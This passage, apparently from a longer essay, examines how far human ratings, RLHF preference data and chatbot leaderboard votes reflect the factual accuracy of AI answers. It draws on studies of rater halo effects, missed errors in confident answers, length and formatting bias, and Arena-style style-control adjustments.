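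Nisbett and Wilson's students could hear the accent for themselves, so they didn't lack information. Raters of AI answers usually have less information when they judge accuracy, so their overall impression can influence the score more. Hosking and colleagues suspect that this happens. A developer can't detect such a halo effect by asking raters how they reached their scores.

### Ratings compared with measured quality

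Medicine, teaching and consumer products all have a long history of ratings, and in each, researchers have compared the ratings with some other measure of quality. The results differ, and the differences help to show when a rating is evidence of a quality that the rater can't see.

In *Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care Are Not Associated with the Technical Quality of Their Care* (2006), John Chang and colleagues compared individual patients' ratings of their care with its technical quality. They had complete data for 236 frail patients aged 65 or older in two managed care organizations. To measure technical quality, they checked records and interviews against more than 200 indicators covering 22 conditions, such as whether a patient with a given disease had received the recommended test. Patients whose doctors communicated better gave higher overall ratings, but there was no statistically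 significant association between technical quality and overall ratings. The study was small and covered only frail older people, so it can't rule out a weak relation.

Asking patients specifically about technical skill doesn't seem to solve the problem. Surveys in China often do this, but *Evaluating Primary Health Care Performance from User Perspective in China* reports that patients' views of technical quality correlate only weakly with measures taken from medical records. The review also cites a study of 4,300 clinics and hospitals in eight countries, which found that good equipment, amenities and supplies were a poor guide to whether staff followed evidence-based guidelines. Even patients who judged a clinic's equipment perfectly would therefore have learned little from it about the quality of the medical care.

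Larger reviews have found more favorable results. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (2013), by Cathal Doyle and colleagues, covered 55 studies and counted 429 positive associations between pat

 experience and measures of safety or effectiveness, and 127 cases of no association. AHRQ cites a 2014 review of nearly three dozen studies, all but one of which found a positive or non-significant correlation between patient experience and clinical quality.

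In that last result, "positive or non-significant" covers both a strong relation and none at all. The result is good evidence against the fear that pleasing patients comes at the expense of treating them well, and RAND's *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (2014) uses the research this way. It doesn't show that patients' ratings can replace a check of the treatment, and RAND's commentary doesn't claim that it does. The commentary answers the complaint that patients lack the expertise to judge their care by pointing out that the surveys ask about experience instead. Its two writers helped develop the CAHPS surveys, so they have a professional stake in the surveys' reputation, but on this point they claim less for the surveys than they might have.

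Chang's result and Doyle's can both be right. Many of the studies in Doyle's review compare whole hospitals or practices. At a hospital with enough well-trained nurses, staff may explain things clearly and also make fewer mistakes. The hospital's average rating would then predict its safety even if no patient could tell whether their own treatment was correct. Good communication can also improve outcomes directly, because patients who understand their medicines are more likely to take them. Finally, some of the outcomes were patients' own reports of their health, and a generally satisfied person might report better health.

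This is probably the best support from outside AI for trusting ratings in aggregate. A company that trains its model carefully might likewise produce answers that are both pleasant and accurate, and its model would then deserve its high rank even if few voters noticed an error. But the link between pleasantness and accuracy depends on how the companies work, and it could change if one of them found a way to make answers more pleasant without making them more accurate.

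As research on student ratings of university teachers has improved, the measured correlation between ratings and student achievement has weakened. The best studies use large courses split into many sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same final exam, so researchers can check whether students of better-rated teachers perform better. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined such studies and reported an average correlation of 0.43 between overall ratings of teachers and student achievement. Bob Uttl and colleagues reanalyzed this literature in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (2017). They found that the high correlations came mostly from studies with few sections, where chance can easily produce a large correlation and journals are more likely to publish the studies that find one. Large studies showed little or no correlation, as did their new analysis of all the studies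 together.

A common exam doesn't measure everything a student learns, so these results can't show that the ratings are worthless. A teacher with high ratings may have inspired students to take another course in the subject. But students attend lectures for months, know how much effort they put in and want to pass. If their ratings are still almost unrelated to what they learned, a visitor's reaction to two paragraphs is unlikely to be a good measure of whether those paragraphs are true.

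In *Navigating by the Stars* (2016), Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein compared the average Amazon star ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products in its own laboratories. The average correlation was 0.18. Of two products in the same category, the one with the higher star rating also had the better test score about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

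There is a simple way to move between the two kinds of figure. If ratings and true quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that the better-rated of two items is also the better one is:

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The arcsine is in radians. With r at 0.18, P is about 56%, close to what de Langhe and colleagues found. Cohen's 0.43 would give 64%, and a correlation of 0.9 would give 86%. A correlation that sounds respectable can therefore leave a buyer with a good chance of picking the worse of two items. Jung and colleagues found a much higher success rate, 74%, for mathematical answers on Arena, but there one answer was right and the other wrong, while two vacuum cleaners may be almost equally good.

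De Langhe and colleagues found two weaknesses in star ratings. Many products had too few ratings for a reliable average, which more ratings would help fix. Expensive products and premium brands also had higher ratings than their test scores justified, and more ratings from the same kind of buyer would not correct this. Yet shoppers in their experiments relied heavily on the average rating when they judged quality, even when it came from only a few buyers. Laboratory scores are also an imperfect standard, since testers choose which features to measure and buyers may care about others.

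### Do raters at least agree about accuracy?

*On the measurability of information quality* (Arazy and Kopak, 2011) tested how far university students agree on the quality of a text. The students rated close to 100 Wikipedia articles on accuracy, completeness, objectivity and representation (clear, concise and consistent presentation). According to the published summary, they agreed more on accuracy than on completeness. If so, accuracy would be easier to judge than the surveys discussed above assume.

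However, Arazy and Kopak later described the result the other way round. In *Heuristic Principles and Differential Judgments in the Assessment of Information Quality* (2017), Arazy, Kopak and Hadar write that agreement in the earlier experiment was low overall, and higher for completeness and representation than for accuracy and objectivity. The later account is more likely to be correct because it comes from the people who ran the experiment, and their new research produced the same pattern.

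The new research also looked for a cause by studying which cues students and librarians looked for when assessing Wikipedia articles, when they stopped looking, and how they reached a decision. People used much the same procedure to judge completeness and representation, but not accuracy and objectivity. Three university librarians then rated a larger set of articles and noted the errors and omissions they found. They again tended to agree on completeness and representation but agreed relatively little on accuracy. Lack of practice is a weak explanation for this disagreement, because librarians are trained to assess sources.

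Neither version of the 2011 result would show that the raters were right. Even if the students had agreed closely on accuracy, they might all have judged it by the number of footnotes. Low agreement is more informative, because when two people disagree about whether a claim is true, one of them must be wrong. If two raters give opposite verdicts on 40% of claims, their average error rate is at least 20%. It may be much higher, since both can be wrong about claims on which they agree.

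Averaging ratings keeps what raters have in common and reduces the rest. If people agree fairly well about presentation but poorly about accuracy, the average of many overall ratings will mostly reflect presentation, even if every rater tried to weigh the two equally. Arazy and Kopak did not test this with AI answers, and a short answer with one clear claim may be easier to agree on than a whole encyclopedia article.

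### Preference data as survey data

AI researchers have begun to apply these ideas to their own ratings. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe human judgements in RLHF as "survey measurements rather than observations of stable underlying preferences". They credit the idea to a 2026 paper by Samantha D'Alonzo, Frauke Kreuter and Serena Booth, which treats preference collection as survey design. They also cite evidence that people change their ratings when they believe the ratings will train an AI system.

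Their own experiments show how much the question can matter. Participants watched pairs of short clips in which a vehicle drove across a grid. It lost points for each move, gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. A person can judge a clip by the points collected or by how far the driving fell short of the best possible choices. These standards can favor different clips, just as winning the lottery is a good outcome even though buying the ticket was a poor decision.

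The researchers changed only the wording of the question, not the points. One version moved people's choices significantly toward counting points. Another, meant to draw attention to the quality of the decisions, moved choices in the intended direction, but not significantly. In a variant of the game that involved chance, the only significant shift was toward a standard that the question was not designed to encourage. The groups had only nine or ten people each, and driving across a grid is very different from reading a chatbot's answer. Still, if wording can change which clip people call better when the scoring is fixed, raters asked which answer is "better" may respond differently from raters asked which has fewer false claims.

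The layout of the task can also affect ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), participants each rated 20 interactions with AI answers in text or audio. Ratings varied with the order of the two answers, their length and how far the participant had got through the session. The researchers excluded anyone who preferred an obviously nonsensical answer in a test at the start. Such a test removes people who aren't reading, but not those who read with reasonable care and can't tell a true claim from a false one. AHRQ warns that inserting a question into a survey can change how people answer the next one, and it requires everyone who uses the CAHPS name to keep the core questions unchanged. AI developers have no common questionnaire like this.

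Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of stressful or distressing work could also shift which answers raters prefer. They argue that a reward model learns an average over the states raters were in when they voted. As an invented example, suppose that rested raters choose the correct answer 60% of the time and exhausted raters 40%. If exhausted raters cast 30% of the votes, the correct answer will win 54% of the time in the training data, and collecting more votes from the same mix of raters won't change that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test this hypothesis but haven't yet shown that the effect occurs.

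Ghafouri and colleagues, who warned that some ratings have no basis, looked for signs of this in existing data. One source was PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. They found 683 cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, or about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person saw the greeting "Hello" answered with an offer of help three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

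The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the exchange was identical but the scores differed by 15 points or more. They classified 25 of these as having no real preference behind them, because the content offered nothing to prefer. They attributed 14 to preferences that raters had made up on the spot from whatever came to mind. In one of those, a rater gave 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The classification relies on the researchers' judgement, and all 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so it can't show what share of all ratings lacks a basis.

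In another dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. These people rated the harm of requests rather than the correctness of answers, and there is no answer key for harm. The result therefore shows that the verdict depends on whose ratings are counted, but not which verdict is better.

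Factual questions have correct answers, but the consistency tests don't check whether a rater knows them. The tests can catch a rater who gives the same answer 10 points one day and 100 the next, but a rater who firmly believes that Saturn has 82 moons, and marks down every answer that gives another number, would pass them all.

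## Whether raters notice factual errors

To find out whether raters notice factual errors, researchers need to know which answers contain them before they look at the ratings. They can check a sample of answers carefully or plant errors themselves.

### How much a factual error lowers a score

Hosking and colleagues started with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and replies to how-to questions. Four language models from 2023 wrote most of them, and the rest were the human-written originals. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as refusals, irrelevance, contradictions and false claims. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. Nobody could join both groups, so the list of errors couldn't influence the overall scores.

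The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error cost:

score = baseline − w₁ × (refusal) − w₂ × (factual error) − …

Each term in brackets is 1 if raters marked the error and 0 if they didn't, so w₁ is the expected loss from a refusal. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and misstatements of the material in the request lowered the score much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had zero weight, but they were the rarest, so the result is weak evidence of how raters would react to them.

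The low weight on factual errors has two possible explanations. The people giving scores may have missed the errors or cared little about them, or the people marking errors may have marked the wrong texts. A regression can't measure how much an error lowers a text's score if the text doesn't contain the error. The agreement figures suggest that marking mistakes played some part. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the people marking errors was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. They also marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts, more than in any model's output. Those texts may really have been less accurate, but this experiment had no checked labels to test that.

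Another result shows that some of the raters' error marks were wrong. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer under a question it had not been written for. Raters gave these misplaced answers the lower score more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, which is what a halo effect would produce. A correct explanation of how to make sloe gin is still correct under a question about bicycles, and the instructions told raters to judge factuality regardless of the request.

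The group that marked errors then gave overall scores. For almost every kind of error, their scores followed the marked errors more closely than the other group's did. Asking people to look for errors evidently makes them give errors more weight in their scores, even if they don't find them all.

### Confident wording

For their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 more answers. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative, sound unsure, use simple words or use complex ones, and generated some answers without any such instruction. Crowdworkers again marked errors. The researchers also labelled 300 answers themselves for each kind of error, because a change of tone might change how many errors a model makes. The figures below exclude refusals.

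| Wording | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in | Crowd rate as a share of the researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

When the three tones were ranked by errors found, the crowdworkers' order was the reverse of the researchers'. The researchers found the fewest errors in the unsure answers, partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers found the most errors there. Complex wording had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers.

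The researchers put quotation marks around "expert" when they describe their own labels. They checked carefully but were not subject specialists, and they accept that the labels are not strictly unbiased. They were testing their own hypothesis, and the labelling can't have been fully blind because a confident answer is easy to recognize. The sample was also small. If the 300 labels were spread evenly over five kinds of wording, each kind had 60, so the 24.6% represents about 14 answers and the 12.5% about 6. A difference that size could be chance, so the labels can't establish that confident answers contained more errors. They are good evidence that crowdworkers missed most of the errors, because the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for sampling error to explain. There is also no sign in them that the unsure answers were worse, although crowdworkers marked errors in those answers about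 three times as often as in the confident ones.

The crowd figures probably understate how often individual raters noticed errors. In the first experiment, the researchers combined four raters' marks by majority vote and counted a tie as half. If they did the same here, four raters who each noticed 30% of errors would produce a combined figure of about 22%. The middle row of the table therefore fits a d of nearly 0.3, where d is the share of raters who notice an error. The same calculation gives a little under 0.2 for confident answers and about 0.55 for unsure ones. These estimates assume that the crowdworkers never marked a true answer as false. If they sometimes did, d was lower.

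Error markers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. This suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes reading a pair and judging each answer for seven kinds of error. The Berkeley students who rejudged Arena's votes spent longer than that on a single choice.

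Raters also preferred confident answers overall. One group's ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with another group's scores for the same answers. Confidence may have raised the scores, or better answers may have sounded more confident. The hidden instructions help to separate these explanations because they were used to change the tone. Answers written under instructions to sound authoritative scored slightly higher, and those written under instructions to sound unsure scored worst.

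Later papers still cite this experiment for the effect of confidence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), for example, cites it to support the claim that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. The closest thing to a replication is *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), in which people read a model's step-by-step explanations, some with flawed reasoning. A confident tone lowered the log-odds of noticing a flaw by 0.49. If half of readers notice a flaw in neutral wording, about 38% would notice it in confident wording. The effect was strongest when the explanation left something out. Tone had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the explanation or said they trusted it, so asking raters about trust would not have revealed the problem.

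It is reasonable to consider how sure someone sounds if they sound less sure when they are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether this could work for AI. They recorded the probability a model internally assigned to its answer and had the model write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence in the answers closely followed the wording. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording misleads raters because chatbots usually sound sure whether or not they are likely to be right.

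### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well people can judge an answer from its text alone. In all, 301 participants each saw 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The researchers summarized the estimates with a measure called AUC:

AUC = P(a random correct answer gets a higher estimate than a random incorrect one)

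Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. A participant who spotted 18% of errors and guessed about the rest would score 0.59. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations left out.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether answers were correct. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 for statements of about nine words that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The data favored no real difference between the two. Explanations could help readers who can recognize a bad argument, but these participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do so. When they overruled a model on the multiple-choice questions,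 they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

These results probably understate how well a careful rater can spot errors. The researchers chose questions that the models often got wrong, and told participants in the trivia experiments not to look anything up. Participants also saw only one answer at a time, while Arena's visitors see two. If one answer gives 274 moons and the other gives 82, the visitor at least knows that something needs checking.

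### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately put errors in answers and had judges compare the answers in pairs. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the results by hand. Some answers were correct, some had one or several factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, two AI models, and 20 people with at least a master's degree, whom the researchers call experts. The table gives some of the resulting Elo scores.

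| Answer | Crowdworkers | "Experts" | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

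Every kind of judge scored the long correct answer highest, which supports trusting votes in aggregate. But the crowdworkers' preference was weak. Their scores imply that it would beat a long answer with several major errors in only about 59% of comparisons. Its lead over an answer with one minor error is small enough to be due to chance.

Crowdworkers also ranked long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, by enough to win about 58% of comparisons. The experts did not, but they ranked long answers with one minor error above short correct ones. Their result is less certain because the experts judged only 200 pairs, about 33 for each kind of answer.

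Raters can have good reason to prefer a longer answer. A 100-word answer usually covers more than a 50-word one, and someone might reasonably accept a wrong date in exchange for twice as much advice. The major errors are harder to justify on those grounds. One sample answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Crowdworkers could doubt that advice without looking anything up, so some probably hadn't read the answers properly. The website made them wait 20 seconds before voting, but most people need longer than that to read two 100-word answers.

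Wu and Aji then asked judges to compare accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. This barely helped the crowdworkers notice errors. For accuracy, they gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955.

### Difficult questions and difficult checks

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether people distrust a model more when the question is hard. They used questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They rated each question from 0 to 100 by how often people expected a human to fail at it. Participants, who were mostly not experts, then saw models' answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure.

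The models made more errors as questions became harder, but participants did not reject more answers. They could tell that a question was difficult and still accepted wrong answers to it. Futurism reported that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers. Zhou and colleagues found a range of difficulty in which people rarely accepted a wrong answer for only two tasks, addition and anagrams. The range included only easy additions but was wider for anagrams.

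Anagrams can be hard to solve but easy to check. The anagram "elmtweoascnednkg" has a difficulty of about 97 out of 100, but anyone can confirm the answer "acknowledgements" by crossing off the letters. To check which city within 27 km of Toronto has the most people, a rater would need a map and a list of populations. The time and knowledge needed to check an answer are therefore a better predictor of whether people will catch an error than the difficulty of the question.

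The models in this study dated from 2020 to 2023. The early ones often dodged a question or produced something that wasn't an answer. The later ones were correct more often, but when they failed, they were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. An evasive reply is obvious to anyone who reads it, so raters would have noticed some of the failures that disappeared.

### Which errors raters catch

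The results can be put in rough order of what a rater must do to find the error.

| Error | What finding it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | reading the answer | near-perfect agreement, and the largest drop in score (Hosking and colleagues) |
| Answer to a different question | comparing it with the question | lower score over 97% of the time (Hosking and colleagues) |
| Wrong solution to an easy sum or an anagram | a few seconds' work | seldom accepted (Zhou and colleagues) |
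| Misstatement of the material in the request | comparing it with that material | marked in 5.0% of answers, against 15.2% by the researchers (Hosking and colleagues) |
| False claim about the world | a search | marked in 4.3% of answers, against 20.3% by the researchers (Hosking and colleagues) |
| Wrong answer to a specialist or trivia question, with no search allowed | knowledge of the subject | judgement slightly better than guessing (Steyvers and colleagues) |

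Raters were good at noticing errors when they only had to read the question and answer or do a quick calculation. They did much worse when they had to consult something else, even if it was on the same screen. For example, checking a summary against a news article takes no special knowledge, but it requires going back to the article for every claim. This pattern fits the theory of satisficing, which holds that people often settle for a good-enough answer to save effort.

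Contradictions probably belong near the top of the table, because a reader can find one without checking anything outside the answer, but the evidence is thin. Hosking and colleagues found a contradiction in only 1.7% of ordinary answers, which is probably a single case, and crowdworkers marked contradictions in 0.2%. Two contradictory statements several paragraphs apart may also be harder to notice than a refusal in the first line.

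People should also catch errors about things they already know, since this takes no extra effort. Someone who has visited every museum in Cincinnati will notice an invented one. But people may misjudge how much they know. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who thought they would do well on a topic were not clearly better at judging answers about it.

Effort can't fully explain what raters miss, because they also overlook repetition, which they could notice just by reading. When answers sounded confident, crowdworkers marked repetition in 1.2% of them and the researchers in 10.5%. A confident tone may make people read less critically in general. Some raters hardly read at all. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes paying almost £800 for crowdworkers to judge summaries of longer texts, after selecting participants and offering a bonus for passing an attention check.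 Only 24% passed the check, which was meant to be simple and visible.

### Better models and rarer errors

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, which made more obvious mistakes than current models. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) distinguishes obvious inventions, which users catch easily, from wrong answers that sound convincing. It adds that people may stop checking if AI is right often enough.

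The newer research supports the general picture but doesn't repeat Hosking and colleagues' comparison of crowdworkers' marks with checked labels. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) examined whether plausible falsehoods planted in a model's answers appeared in users' finished work. The 77 participants solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip, according to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Participants whose work contained few of the falsehoods read the task carefully first and worked more independently once they had verified the answer. Those whose work contained many often pasted in whole paragraphs, and some hesitated over a false statement but used it anyway. Such hesitation matters for ratings because a vote doesn't record the rater's doubts.

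Professional training doesn't guarantee that raters will notice factual errors either. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees judged whether AI output contained invented material. They were right 55% of the time, and 44.2% of the time in complex cases. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time if half the cases contained invented material.

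Developers could also try to make errors easier to find. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring "error verifiability" as a separate quality of a model's answers. Its human test was small, with 19 undergraduates judging answers to 40 mathematics problems, and was mainly meant to identify which AI judges behave like people.

Checking answers becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer. If checking an answer takes four minutes and one answer in five contains an error, a rater who checks everything finds an error every 20 minutes on average. If one in fifty does, finding an error takes more than three hours on average, and a volunteer rating answers for a leaderboard has little reason to continue checking.

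Even raters who notice every error would have trouble showing which of two very accurate models is better. Suppose that one model is wrong on 20% of questions and the other on 40%, that their errors are independent, and that raters split evenly when both answers are right or both are wrong. If raters notice every error, the better model wins 60% of votes. If the models are wrong on 2% and 4% of questions, the better one still makes half as many errors but wins only 51% of votes. If raters then notice only 30% of errors and otherwise split evenly, its share falls to 50.3%, and it would take about 107,000 leaderboard votes between the two models to distinguish that from a tie.

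## How far leaderboard votes follow accuracy, length and formatting

On a leaderboard, the longer answer usually wins. Scale AI found that an answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preference on a site where visitors compared chatbots that AI agents had trained. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

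This may be because visitors like long answers or because the better models write more. To find out which, leaderboard operators have to compare long and short answers from the same models.

### Holding length and formatting constant

Arena does this with style control, which the research group that founded the site introduced in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes how the group added four measures of presentation to the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that turns votes into scores:

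P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here a and b are the two models' scores. The four z's are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and pieces of bold text. Each γ measures how strongly that difference is linked to the vote. To compute a z, LMSYS divides the difference by the sum, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as nearly equal and 40 against 20 counts as a large gap. It then rescales the result so that 1 is one standard deviation, a typical gap for the site.

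The regression estimates the scores and the coefficients together. It can separate them because a model's answer is sometimes longer than a given rival's and sometimes shorter. If the model wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. If one model's answers were always exactly twice as long as everyone else's, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether people liked the model or the length.

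LMSYS fitted the formula with different sets of features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length mattered most. The formatting coefficients shrink when length enters the formula because long answers also tend to have more lists, headers and bold text. The adjustment changed the ranking as follows, both for all questions and for a subset of hard ones:

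| Model | All questions: before → after | Hard questions: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Users had been asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The adjusted ranking was popular because it was closer to what they expected, but that doesn't prove it was more accurate. Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues.

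### A worked example

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of about 70 Elo points. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. A's answers have 600 tokens and B's have 300, with the same formatting. The relative difference in length is (600 − 300) / (600 + 300), or 0.33. Suppose this difference is one standard deviation, so z = 1.

With the 2024 coefficient, length accounts for 0.249 of the 0.405. The remaining 0.156 corresponds to a win rate of 53.9%, so adjusting for length cuts A's lead from 70 points to 27. If A also used one standard deviation more lists, headers and bold text, those would account for another 13 points and leave A ahead by 14.

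The adjusted lead estimates how far ahead A would be if both models' answers had the same length and formatting. Voters could still prefer A for its accuracy, tone or humor, and the formula doesn't separate these reasons.

### What the adjustment removes and what it misses

Some answers are longer because they contain more substance. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a problem step by step, which also makes it more likely to be right. The length coefficient then includes some of the value that voters place on right answers, so adjusting for length removes some of the credit that models earned for being right. One chatbot tested by Huang and colleagues wrote answers with a median length of 473 characters, and a fifth of them had fewer than 150. A visitor who asked for an explanation and got a single sentence had a good reason to vote for the other chatbot. Style control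 still raised the short-answer chatbot's score by 91 points, although it remained in last place.

The formula also adjusts only for the features it includes. Arena later tried adding emoji and tone, using an AI model to sort conversations into five categories from very negative to very positive. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. After the adjustment for emoji and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

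None of these features measures how confident an answer sounds, which is a serious gap because Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in confident answers. Scale AI added loading time as a feature and found that users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. It suspects that users take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but slower models may also differ in ways its formula doesn't account for.

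The coefficients vary from site to site. In the first round of voting run by Huang and colleagues, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17). In the second round, with new versions of the chatbots, length rose to 0.39 and bold text fell to about zero. There were few votes, and the plausible range for the first length coefficient was −0.04 to 0.37. Arena has much more data but has had a similar difficulty. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company noticed in August 2025 that presentation affected votes differently when models could search the web, and it returned the leaderboard for those models to unadjusted scores while it studied the matter.

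Even a perfect adjustment for presentation would not correct for errors that voters miss. Suppose one model is always right, its rival is always wrong but better presented, and only 5% of voters notice the errors. If the other 95% choose the correct answer just 20% of the time, the correct model wins 24% of votes and trails by 200 rating points. Fully removing the effect of presentation would split the votes of that 95% evenly, so the correct model would win 52.5% of all votes and lead by only 17 points. If no voters noticed the errors, the two models' adjusted scores would be equal.

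### Do adjusted rankings agree better with capability tests?

If style control removes a bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) checked this in *What Wins a Vote?* with data from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. They ranked 116 models using 137,293 votes in French that picked a winner. Some conversations had continued after the vote, so they reconstructed the text each voter could see at the time.

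The researchers measured each answer's formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. They calculated variety as the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words, which hardly depends on the answer's total length. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when they considered bold alone, 19% after controlling for other formatting features, and 11% after also controlling for length and language. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds, and greater length with 8.3%.

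These effects are modest, since an 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% win rate only to 52.6%. The effects are also hard to interpret, because varied vocabulary may be pleasant to read, or it may indicate that the answer is specific and uses the right technical terms.

Bold text was less strongly linked to votes in longer conversations. It was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, compared with 3.1% when they voted after several. Voters who have seen more of a model's answers may have better evidence and so rely less on formatting. However, people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The link between bold text and votes was strongest on questions about politics, law and health, although some of the estimates by subject are imprecise. If bold text does influence voters, that is a problem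 for anyone who uses votes to choose a medical chatbot.

Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on its own version of style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and older model, still ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash fell from 5th to 12th, and Pro from 15th to 27th.

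Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks. Six are standard sets of problems, and one is an index built from many such sets. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings put the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
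|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
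| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Votes carry some information about capability. With a correlation of about 0.7, the higher-ranked of two models is also the more capable one roughly three times in four. The correlation comes from models that differ widely in capability, so it would probably be lower among the top few.

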